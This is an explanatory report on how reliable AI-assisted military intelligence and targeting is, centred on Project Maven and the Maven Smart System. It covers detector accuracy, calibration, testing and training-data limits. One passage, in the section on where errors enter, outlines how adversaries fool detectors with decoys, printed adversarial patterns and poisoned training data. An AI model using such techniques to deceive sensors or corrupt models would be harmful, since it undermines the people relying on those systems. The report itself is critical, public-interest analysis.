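# The reliability of AI-assisted intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance

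## What does AI do in military intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance?

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military work of collecting and interpreting information about an adversary or an area. NATO's *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* defines surveillance as the persistent monitoring of a target and reconnaissance as a shorter effort to answer one specific military question. Intelligence is what analysts conclude after combining the results with other information. For example, a drone that circles a town for a week is doing surveillance, one that flies out once to see whether a bridge still stands is doing reconnaissance, and the assessment that enemy troops will probably cross that bridge on Friday is intelligence. Sources of information include satellites, radar aircraft, radio receivers and soldiers watching a road.

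Armed forces now use AI for parts of this work. Computer-vision models, which learn from labelled pictures, mark objects in drone video and satellite images. Other software places those marks on a shared map with reports from other sensors, and language models help staff search and summarise the combined information. The best-documented case is Project Maven, a US military programme that began in 2017, together with the Maven Smart System (MSS). MSS, built by the American data-analysis company Palantir, displays Maven's detections and supports targeting. Commanders decide where to send troops and what to strike partly from what such systems show them, so errors in the display can lead to deaths.

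### More imagery than people can watch

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States had more cameras in the air than trained analysts to watch them. Some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imagery company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from the company's satellites, CSIS notes. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar's images alone would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year.

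The analysts who did watch spent much of their time on clerical work. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who oversaw Maven's start, put the share at 80 percent in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). An analyst who saw something typically typed it into a spreadsheet. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until 2021, later said that 97 percent of the effort went on getting the data together and 3 percent on analysing it. Both men were advocates for the programme and these are round estimates, but the UK government's *JDN 1/23*, a doctrine note on ISR from January 2023, also lists the finite capacity to process and exploit what sensors collect among the main limits on the work. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles American satellite and map intelligence,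 says the agency's kind of data could triple within five to ten years.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He first gave the team the narrow task of labeling data and supplying algorithms to detect and classify objects in drone video and raise alerts, for the campaign against the Islamic State. The algorithms were initially meant to cover 38 classes of object. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

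The first models reached special operations troops in Somalia before the end of that year. The operators found them useless and disconnected them, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of reporter Katrina Manson's book on the project. The models later gave some help. During one raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen, though more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage. Cukor deliberately sent immature systems to real wars. According to Manson in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, he argued that only use in the field would improve them and teach troops when to trust them.

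At first, users saw Maven's detections in the software they already used to watch drone video. From 2018 Cukor worked with Palantir and other organisations on a dedicated platform, and Palantir's prototype became MSS. Google, an early contractor, left after its employees protested. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing MSS for targeting in 2020 and refined it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which drew on interviews and a visit to one exercise, found that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a much-admired cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than two thousand staff. This finding is about efficiency and does not show whether the targets were correct. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the same corps used Maven to find "points of interest" for Ukrainian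 forces, 267 of them on its busiest day, according to Kraus.

Maven is the whole programme, including the detection models. MSS is the platform on which people see the detections alongside much other data. In 2022 the Pentagon split responsibility between NGA, which produced the computer-vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the MSS licences and managed the text functions. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered oversight of MSS to move entirely to the digital office. He also told officials to make MSS a program of record, a formally approved programme in the defence budget, by the end of September. Palantir's contract for MSS began at $480 million in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised its ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The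 digital office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". In November 2026 Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directed the MSS programme, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

Every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations for a region or function, uses the Maven Smart System (MSS), according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In May 2025, NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, said Maven had 20,000 active users (Breaking Defense, 2025). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and more than 100,000 for September, after the war with Iran had begun, according to *More than 100K personnel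 use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Whitworth's figure counted people who reached Maven through some 35 different tools, so it may not be directly comparable with Mazol's. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to its version in 2024, according to CSIS, while Manson says the system has more than 150 feeds and draws on the work of more than fifty companies.

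NATO acquired its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and NATO has cleared it for its classified network, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2026).

### From sensor to commander

British doctrine divides ISR into five activities: tasking a sensor, collecting data, processing the data into usable form, exploiting it to produce intelligence, and disseminating the result. Work's memo founding Maven assigned it the last three. Following a single observation through all five shows what the software does at each stage.

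Suppose officers at a headquarters want to know whether an adversary has moved missile launchers into a district. A satellite photographs a long, eight-wheeled vehicle beside a warehouse, half under trees. Resolution, sun angle, cloud and foliage limit what anyone can learn from the picture, because no later stage can restore detail the sensor did not record.

A detector, which is a model that marks objects and names their type, then scans the image. It learns to do this from many images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its boxes and labels agree with the human ones. For the vehicle by the warehouse, the output might be the coordinates of a box, the class "missile launcher" and a confidence score of 0.82. The score ranks this detection against others, but it isn't necessarily the chance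 that the detection is right.

Software then combines the detection with other reports, matching them by place and time. These might include a radar track of a heavy vehicle on a nearby road, an intercepted radio call, and the warehouse's entry in the target database. The database records the function and status of sites, and staff use it to draw up strike lists. Agreement among reports is good evidence when their sources are independent, but three reports that all come from one satellite image still count as one source. The UK government note calls this hazard circular reporting.

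MSS shows the detection as a yellow box over the image. Users can also work from a map and switch other kinds of data on and off on it. Before MSS, analysts consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts between terminals. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, credits MSS with replacing "six, eight, ten" such systems.

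An analyst reviews the box and accepts or rejects the label. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Stanley showed how a user turns a mark on the screen into an entry in the targeting workflow: "left click, right click, left click." The software can then rank the aircraft or missiles within reach by time, distance and fuel. The commander approves or refuses a strike, and after a strike analysts examine new imagery for damage. By the time the commander decides, a patch of pixels with a score of 0.82 may be listed as a missile launcher at a known depot, and the commander will know the identification is uncertain only if someone has passed that information along.

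### Measuring a detector

Detection, in the strict sense, means finding that an object occupies some part of an image, and classification means assigning the object a type. A false alarm is a report of an object that is absent or of another type. Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct. Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector reports.

Suppose the district contains 40 launchers. The detector reports 50, of which 30 are real launchers and 20 are false alarms. Its precision is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent, and its recall is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. Developers or users can trade one measure against the other by setting a threshold, a confidence score below which the software discards detections. Raising the threshold usually removes false alarms, but also some real launchers.

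| Search | Reports | Correct | False alarms | Missed launchers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District, low threshold | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60% | 75% |
| District, high threshold | 25 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| Ten times the area, low threshold | 230 | 30 | 200 | 10 | 13% | 75% |

In the last row, the headquarters searches ten times the area. The added land looks much like the district but holds no launchers, so false alarms grow tenfold while correct reports stay at 30. Precision falls to 13 percent, although the detector is the same. A precision figure from a test therefore applies only where the objects are about as common as they were in the test.

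False alarms are also easier for people to catch than missed targets. An analyst who checks every box can strike out the false alarms, but the ten missed launchers have no boxes. To find them, the analyst has to search the imagery by eye, which is the work the detector was supposed to save.

Confidence scores need their own measure, calibration, which is how closely the scores match the share of detections that are correct. In a well-calibrated detector, about 80 percent of the detections that score 0.8 are correct, so an analyst can read the score as a probability. Without calibration, a score of 0.82 means only that the detection is more likely to be correct than one that scored 0.75.

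### Four questions an observation can leave open

Intelligence staff face ambiguity when the evidence fits more than one account of a situation. The vehicle by the warehouse can be ambiguous in four ways.

The first uncertainty is whether anything is there at all, since a long shape under trees may be a vehicle or a shadow. The second is what the object is, as an apparent launcher could be a mobile crane or an inflatable copy. The third is whether the database is still correct. It may list a warehouse as a munitions depot based on a five-year-old report, and a food distributor may have moved in since. The last is intent, because a real launcher, correctly identified and photographed an hour ago, may be there to fire, to hide, to undergo repairs, or to be seen by a satellite.

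Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others. A sharper image helps to establish presence and identity. To find out whether the record is still accurate, someone has to check its date and look again, perhaps with a source that shows who goes in and out. Intent is harder still to establish, because analysts have to infer it from conduct over time, communications and knowledge of the adversary. Murray (2016), then head of ISR at NATO headquarters, made a similar distinction in *How NATO Makes the Unknown Known*, writing that surveillance and reconnaissance help to answer what, when and where, but that answering how and why takes a combination of sources.

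Precision and recall, as testers normally compute them for a detector, measure only how well it detects and identifies objects. Even a detector with perfect scores on both would not tell a commander who now uses the warehouse or what the launcher crew has orders to do. Maven's developers have tried other methods for inferring intent, including language models. More data may not solve the problem either. The UK government note attributes a growing ambiguity of data to its variety, volume and speed of change.

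### Where errors enter

A detector can fail when the conditions of use differ from its training data, a problem called domain shift. It mostly affects presence and identity, meaning that the model misses objects or misidentifies them. Probasco reports that soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed an algorithm performing worse when the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The soldiers had developers at hand and a 90-day update cycle. A unit in combat may take longer to notice the drop in performance, or may assume that there are no targets.

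An adversary can cause the same failures deliberately. British doctrine describes efforts to hide from observation, deceive sensors and lead analysts to false conclusions. Adversaries can do the equivalent of each against AI. They can place a decoy for the sensor to record, print a pattern that can exploit a weakness in the detection model, or tamper with training data to create such a weakness in advance. They can also mislead others about their intentions, for instance by parking real launchers in the open to suggest an attack that they do not plan.

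Stored records can become wrong even without enemy interference or a detector fault. An entry can be accurate when an analyst writes it and false a year later. A platform that combines many sources can show a new image of a building and an old note about its function together on one map, but the new image does not make the note any more current.

The last point of entry is the person at the screen. CSIS argues that MSS can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour because humans still validate the labels, but this holds only if they really check them. One officer told Manson that agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession felt like "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson has since warned that the process now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. Army leaders want units to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If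 a cell of 20 people divided these evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per target.

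## How accurate are the systems in use?

Whether an analyst can safely check a target in 72 seconds depends partly on how often the detector is wrong. Most of what outsiders know about Maven's accuracy comes from journalists, especially Katrina Manson, who covers the programme for Bloomberg. The figures are for different models, years and tasks, and other outlets have changed the meaning of some when repeating them.

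### The public figures

The most widely quoted figures date from February 2024. According to Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a podcast episode about Manson's reporting, people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identify a tank about 84 percent of the time, while Maven does so closer to 60 percent of the time. Experts told Manson that Maven's accuracy could fall as low as 30 percent when an image contained snow or cloud, or when the software searched for a new type of object. The episode does not mention who ran the test, when, or on how many images.

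A week into Maven's first combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which credits Defense One. By Manson's account, however, more than half of the early models' detections in Somalia were wrong. She explained to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off. It also marked so many things that the analysts soon stopped using it. Both accounts may be accurate. A detector that finds 80 of 100 objects and also raises 100 false alarms has found 80 percent of what is there, but 100 of its 180 reports, or 56 percent, are wrong.

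*Point, click, destroy* (2026) reviews Manson's 2026 book and reports later figures from it. Models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 percent rate in the Philippines, where the background was jungle. Well into its use in Ukraine, Maven still made ten false detections per square kilometre. The review also describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that was about to strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second.

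More recent evidence is more limited. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has by all accounts improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it gives figures only for gains in speed and staffing. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition had not succeeded aboard drones, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate concerns his own field and does not describe Maven.

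### The 2024 figure and the war with Iran

Some pages published in 2026 wrongly present the 60 percent figure as a measurement from the war with Iran, which began on 28 February of that year. Livingstone's article, which appeared in Military Times on 24 March and also in Air Force Times, repeated the figures of 60 and 84 percent and put the figure for bad conditions at below 30 percent. She attributed them to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. Developments Today then reported that Maven's accuracy "in the Iran campaign" was about 60 percent. It cited Defense News, for which Livingstone also writes, but her article does not assess accuracy in Iran.

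Developments Today also took the figure to mean that about two in five of Maven's targets contained errors serious enough to affect a strike. In Bloomberg's report, the figure measured only how often the software recognised a tank. It covers the detector alone, before any analyst has reviewed its output, and was two years old when the war began. The wording had started to broaden in 2024, when *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter item summarising Bloomberg's reporting, said "objects" instead of a tank.

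The 60 percent figure is weak evidence of Maven's accuracy in Iran because developers had two more years to improve the models and the targets were different. Livingstone notes that Iran's fixed military installations are far less concealed than most positions on the Ukrainian front.

### What "60 percent accurate" leaves out

The first details missing from Maven's accuracy results are which model was tested and on which objects. Maven has always included more than one detection model. In 2021 and 2022 the team reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Developers then improved the Maven Smart System more than fifty times in the first ten months of that work, Bloomberg reports. One model's accuracy on tanks does not establish its accuracy on rocket launchers, or its accuracy on tanks after retraining.

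Accuracy also depends on the task. Detecting a ship is easier than identifying its class, and for some purposes detection is enough. Manson told Bateman that planners might accept a model that detects vessels without identifying them if they were confident that only enemy ships remained in the area. Using the same model in a harbour full of ferries would be far more dangerous.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a match between the detector's box and the one a person drew. A common rule requires the area the two boxes share to be at least half of the total area they cover together. Detections of small objects often fail this test because the box is off by a few pixels. In an image where each pixel covers half a metre, a tank seven metres long and three and a half wide fills a box of 14 by 7 pixels. If the detector's box is the right size but three pixels too far right and three too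 low, the boxes share 44 pixels of the 152 they cover together, a ratio of 0.29. The tester records a miss and a false alarm, although any analyst who saw the box would find the tank.

In video, a detector's score also depends on whether evaluators count frames or objects, as the flickering in Somalia illustrates. A truck that stays in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames at 30 frames per second. A detector that marks it in 180 of those frames scores 60 percent if evaluators count each frame, but 100 percent if they count each truck.

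"60 percent accurate" could refer to recall, meaning the system found 60 of every 100 tanks, or to precision, meaning 60 of every 100 tanks it reported were real. The testers may instead have shown it pictures that each contained one vehicle and counted how often it chose the right name. Bloomberg's wording, about correctly identifying a tank, fits recall or the naming test best but does not rule out precision. Developments Today assumes precision in its figure of two in five. Each of these results also depends on the confidence threshold the testers chose, which Bloomberg does not give.

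| Setting | Published figure | Closest standard measure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First combat trials | About 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and buildings | Unclear, possibly recall | Trajectory Magazine |
| Somalia, early models | More than half of detections wrong | Precision, below 50% | Kraus |
| Afghanistan, then the Philippines | 70% success, then 30% | Unclear | *Point, click, destroy* |
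| 18th Airborne Corps, by February 2024 | 60% for Maven and 84% for people, on a tank | Recall or correct naming | Bloomberg |
| Ukraine, well after deployment | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometre | False alarms by area | *Point, click, destroy* |

These figures do not include both precision and recall for any one model at the same threshold. Without both, a commander cannot tell how many reports are false or how many targets the system missed.

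Software that scores 60 percent can still find more objects than corps staff who score 84 percent, because people can look at only part of the imagery. Mark Munsell, a senior NGA official, told Manson that Maven's biggest advantage was scale. If 100 vehicles are scattered evenly through a day's images and the staff have time to view a tenth of them, they will find about eight vehicles. A detector that scans every image with 60 percent recall will find 60. Whether this helps depends on how many false alarms the detector also produces.

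### When real targets are rare

Precision can fall much further than it did in the search for launchers when an area has few vehicles. If 100 square kilometres hold 20 vehicles, a detector with 60 percent recall marks 12 of them. If it also produces ten false alarms per square kilometre, analysts receive 1,000 false reports along with the 12 correct ones, a precision of about 1.2 percent.

These numbers are illustrative. The recall and false-alarm rate resemble two published figures for Maven, but those figures probably come from different models and conditions, so the result is not an estimate of Maven's precision.

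In general, precision is *rd* / (*rd* + *f*), where *r* is recall, *d* is the number of real objects per square kilometre and *f* is the number of false alarms per square kilometre. In the example, *rd* is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12 correct reports per square kilometre, against ten false ones. For half the reports to be correct, false alarms would have to fall by a factor of 83, to 0.12 per square kilometre, or about one in every eight square kilometres.

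The same detector is much more precise where vehicles are common. If an armoured column has 50 vehicles in one square kilometre, the detector marks 30 of them and raises ten false alarms, so its precision is 75 percent. A detector that raises ten false alarms per square kilometre would therefore be tolerable over a crowded depot but close to useless over open country. The review of Manson's book does not specify which kind of ground the figure covers.

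Human review can remove most of the false alarms. If analysts keep 90 percent of the true reports and 2 percent of the false ones, about 11 true reports and 20 false ones remain, and precision rises from 1.2 to about 35 percent. Nearly two thirds of the reports that pass review are still wrong. Precision after review depends mostly on how many false reports the analysts let through.

| Stage | True reports | False reports | Precision | Share of the 20 vehicles found |
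|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 12 | 1,000 | 1.2% | 60% |
| Analysts keep 5% of false reports | 10.8 | 50 | 18% | 54% |
| Analysts keep 2% of false reports | 10.8 | 20 | 35% | 54% |
| Analysts keep 0.5% of false reports | 10.8 | 5 | 68% | 54% |

Reviewing all 1,012 reports would also take one person almost three hours at ten seconds each, and hurrying would probably let more false ones through. If a second analyst checked the reports the first one kept, and was equally good but made unrelated mistakes, precision would rise to about 96 percent. In practice the two analysts are likely to make the same mistakes, because the false reports that survive the first check are the rocks and sheds that look most like vehicles.

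Another remedy is to search less ground. If other intelligence points to five square kilometres that contain ten of the vehicles, the detector returns six true reports and 50 false ones. Precision rises to about 11 percent, nine times the earlier figure, but nobody searches for the other ten vehicles.

### Confidence scores and calibration

Analysts could sort through such a list faster if the confidence scores told them how likely each report was to be right. They do so only if the detector is well calibrated, and testers can measure this. They run the detector on images for which they know the truth, sort its detections into groups by score, and compare the average score in each group with the share that proved correct. This invented example uses 1,000 detections:

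| Group | Detections | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 400 | 0.95 | 280 | 70% | 25 points |
| Middle scores | 300 | 0.75 | 165 | 55% | 20 points |
| Low scores | 300 | 0.55 | 150 | 50% | 5 points |

Testers summarise the result as the expected calibration error, which is the average of the gaps weighted by group size. Here it is 17.5 percentage points. The scores in the example still carry some information, because higher ones are right more often. But they overstate the chance of being right in every group, and most of all in the highest-scoring group, which an analyst would be least inclined to check.

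A well-calibrated detector can still fail to separate real vehicles from false alarms. If a model gave every report in the 100-square-kilometre search a score of 0.012, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, because 12 of the 1,012 reports are real vehicles, but its scores would not help anyone find those 12.

Confidence scores that are well calibrated in one place can mislead in another, even if the model recognises vehicles equally well in both. Suppose 100 detections in a test area score about 0.8, and 80 of them are correct. In a second area of the same size, with similar ground but a tenth as many vehicles, the detector will give about eight correct detections and 20 false ones at that score, so only about 29 percent will be correct. Developers can adjust the scores to fit the new area, but they first need to gather and check a sample of detections there, which may take days in a war.

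Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported a case of poor calibration in an experimental US target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test in 2021. The program first worked with data from a sensor that had a slanted view and was searching for one surface-to-surface missile. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90 percent. He blamed the training data, the usual reason accuracy falls when conditions change.

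If the 90 percent was an average score, the program's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 65 percentage points. An analyst who believed the scores would have expected one report in ten to be wrong, when about three in four were. The overconfidence was arguably worse for the analyst than the low accuracy, because if the scores had also dropped to about 0.25, they would have shown that the program was unreliable. Simpson also considered the misplaced confidence more worrying than the error rate.

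The account is credible, since the official responsible had little reason to make an Air Force project look bad, but it is only his spoken summary, with a rounded figure and no number of images. Later versions claim more than he did. Livingstone writes that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", and Developments Today refers to a field evaluation, but Defense One describes a test in which the sensor and the viewing angle changed. Developments Today adds that Maven's scores also do not fall in bad conditions and that its operators have reported similar mismatches. Livingstone's article supports neither statement. The Air Force program was not Maven, and the test shows only that this kind of failure can happen.

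### Who tests the models

Much of Maven's testing has taken place in military exercises. Bloomberg describes the 18th Airborne Corps as the programme's largest operational test bed. In the corps's live-fire exercises, the algorithm identified a target, such as a tank, and a soldier then fired on it. These exercises test the whole chain from image to weapon. They are less suited to measuring false alarms, because a firing range with a few known targets poorly represents the ground a detector has to search in a war.

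In August 2024 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a pilot scheme to try to set a common standard, the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. It was to cover conventional computer vision and generative AI. Whitworth argued that good models matter because positive identification decides whether the United States has to make "some sort of an apology", according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*.

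NGA's accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program’s model development and test procedures" (NGA, 2024), which means that assessors examine how a team builds and tests its models. NGA does not describe accreditation as certifying a model's accuracy, and its announcement sets no minimum precision or recall. MeriTalk (2025) reports that by May 2025 the agency had written formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, a document that summarises a model for its users. It had accredited two models, one from its own Maven programme and one from a partner in the intelligence community.

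A good argument for examining procedures is that teams change their models often. Manson told Bateman that in 2022 staff supporting Ukraine had algorithms retrained overnight. A certificate for one version would be weak evidence of how the next day's version performs. If the procedure includes a sound test of every new version, accrediting the procedure also covers later versions. But a sound procedure can still produce a model that performs badly in a particular place, so a unit would also need recent results for the terrain and targets it faces.

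By May 2026 NGA had launched a campaign to accredit computer-vision algorithms, inviting companies to put them through a 90-day process. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for ‘always-on’ intelligence* reports that accredited firms could gain an advantage in competing for contracts, because buyers would regard their models as vetted for operational use. This gives companies a reason to submit to scrutiny but also to tune their models to the test, so it is important that NGA keep its test images secret and replace them regularly. NGA also has more at stake in the results than an outside assessor would, because it has produced Maven's computer-vision models and runs the scheme that accredited one of them.

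The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed the effort to link the sensors and commanders of all the US services. The Maven Smart System is now a core part of that effort. According to CSIS's summary of the GAO's April 2025 report, the Pentagon still lacked a framework for guiding the effort, had not yet set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them, and had limited awareness of the lessons from its own experiments. These findings concern management and do not measure how often Maven's detections are right. They still matter for testing, because a unit that never hears of another unit's failed experiment may repeat the failure in combat.

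### What stays secret

According to Kraus, Maven has been exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests for years, and its budget is classified. Much of NGA's AI work runs on classified systems. Manson told Bateman that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable, where it is not, and when officers have decided not to rely on it. She said that assuring the public that a human always makes the decision is not enough.

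Some of this secrecy has an obvious military purpose. An adversary who knew that a detector missed a certain launcher under snow, or below a certain size, would know how to hide. That argument is strongest for results broken down by target and condition, and weaker for basic facts about a test, such as whether a published 60 percent refers to precision or recall, or what year it was measured. Without those facts, journalists and members of Congress have kept using a number from early 2024 to discuss a war in 2026.

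Secrecy also prevents outsiders from inferring the systems' accuracy from the results of strikes. Shabibi (2026) points out in *Maven's dawn* that the US government has not disclosed how many of its strikes Maven's algorithms have aided since reaching Iraq and Syria in December 2017. Even with a complete list of strikes and casualties, a researcher could not tell which strikes involved AI.

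## How does training data limit accuracy?

Outsiders cannot check most of Maven's accuracy figures, but in the failures that officials and journalists have described, the models did worst on scenes unlike those in their training images. A detector learns what a missile launcher looks like only from the images its developers collect and the labels people attach to them, so gaps and mistakes in that data carry over into its output.

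### How a detector learns from labels

Detectors usually learn from images that people have labeled with boxes and class names, a method called supervised learning. For each training image, the software compares the model's boxes and class probabilities with the human labels and calculates a penalty called the loss. It then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss.

A common penalty, or loss, for the class name is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. If the label is "launcher" and the model gave that class a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22.

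This formula gives wrong labels a strong influence. Suppose a model has learned to recognise trucks, and it gives one truck a 0.99 probability of being a truck and a 0.01 probability of being a launcher. If the label is correct, the loss is 0.01 and the software barely changes the model. If a labeller has mistakenly marked the truck as a launcher, the loss is 4.61 and the software pushes the model towards the mistake. Correct examples can outweigh a few scattered errors, but not an error that labellers make every time they see a certain vehicle.

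Training data also needs variety, because a model that sees too many similar examples can overfit, matching them so closely that it misclassifies new images. In *The Battle with Data*, an introduction to machine learning for military planners, Whitty (2022) therefore describes good data as accurately labeled and drawn from diverse sources under varied circumstances.

### Why military labels are scarce

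Developers of commercial models could start with the thousands or even millions of labelled pictures of birds and stop signs on the internet. Military developers have far fewer pictures to start with. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used public photographs compiled by their Dutch research institute, TNO, which included only about 50 pictures of each of 18 types of military vehicle.

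If one person took two minutes to label an image and another took a minute to check it, 10,000 images would take 500 hours of work. If each of the two dozen or so algorithms that the Maven team kept for Ukraine needed its own set of 10,000 images, labelling and checking them all would take about 12,000 hours, or six years of work for one person.

Unlabelled images are sometimes plentiful. NGA has an unclassified store of 1.4 million satellite images on which companies, universities and agencies can train models. The agency reports that its Maven programme has produced "millions of labels and computer vision detections", but this total includes both the material people prepared for training and the output of the finished models.

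Maven's early labellers were volunteers from the armed services. Katrina Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that their work was not accurate or consistent enough, and that some became so fed up they wrote expletives on the images. The team then tried several companies, with mixed success. Manson said labelling problems continue.

Some labels are hard for anyone to assign. Whitworth, then NGA's director, called distinguishing combatants from non-combatants one of the hardest tasks in targeting, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push*. From above, a farmer's pickup and a militia's pickup may look identical. Labellers who know from other intelligence which is which can label both correctly, but the model receives only the pixels and cannot learn a difference that is not in them.

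Labellers can also disagree about what they see. If two labellers each identified a tank correctly 84 percent of the time, which is Bloomberg's figure for corps staff, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on only 71 percent of images. Labellers usually have more time than staff in an operation, so their error rate may be lower.

*Evaluating Generative Image Expansion for Long-Range Maritime Vision Tasks*, a 2026 Howard University paper by Nias, Aryal and colleagues, provides more direct evidence of disagreement. Two people used the same written criteria and reference examples to rate pictures of naval ships as poor, moderate or high in quality. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.40 overall and 0.19 for pictures in which the ship was an eighth of its original size. The raters judged how usable partly artificial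 images were and did not have to name the ships, so the study is only indirect evidence about military labels. Still, it suggests that agreement falls as targets become smaller, and targets in overhead imagery are often small.

Organisations also divide objects into different categories. The TNO team labelled its public photographs by exact type, such as T-72 or Leopard 2, but labelled vehicles in video from Ukraine by function, such as armoured personnel carrier. To merge such collections, someone must translate one set of categories into the other, and a model cannot learn to distinguish types of carrier from images labelled only "armoured personnel carrier". NGA is working with other agencies to agree on common categories.

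### The $708 million labelling contract

In September 2024 the agency invited bids for Sequoia, a contract to label data for Maven and other programmes. The contract has a ceiling of $708 million over at most seven years (NGA, 2024). Worldwide spending on data labelling two years earlier was an estimated $800 million, according to Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country’s largest data-labeling effort*. NGA orders work as needed, so it may spend less than the ceiling. Some of the money will go to language processing and other uses besides imagery.

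In September 2025, NGA awarded the Sequoia data-labelling contract to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company then five years old, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). The company, which specialises in labelling for classified systems, announced the award that November. Its partners include BAE Systems and Vantor, the satellite-imagery company formerly called Maxar Intelligence, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* (2025).

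In August 2026 Enabled Intelligence hired Seekr as a subcontractor to build AI agents that speed up labelling and quality checks. The companies say they will keep to an accuracy standard of 95 percent (Edwards, *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, 2026). A local development agency repeated the figure of about 95 percent in an announcement (Newsroom America, *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet*, 2026).

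The 95 percent figure comes from the company and might cover only the boxes that labellers drew, in which case vehicles they overlooked would not lower it. It also does not show how the remaining 5 percent are distributed. In a set of 10,000 labels, 500 errors scattered across all classes would probably do limited harm, but if most of them were launchers labelled as trucks, the model would learn to classify launchers as trucks.

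Using AI agents to label images could make such consistent errors more common. Two people who label the same vehicle may make different mistakes, and comparing their labels would reveal them. An agent that mislabels one kind of vehicle will probably do so in the same way across thousands of images, so people need to label a sample of those images themselves before seeing the agent's labels.

### Maven's losses in new terrain

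Maven's developers initially trained their models mostly on drone video from the Middle East, because American forces were fighting there and drones were already filming. Even in the war zones where they began, the models labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017, and trees as people and rocks as buildings in Afghanistan the next year.

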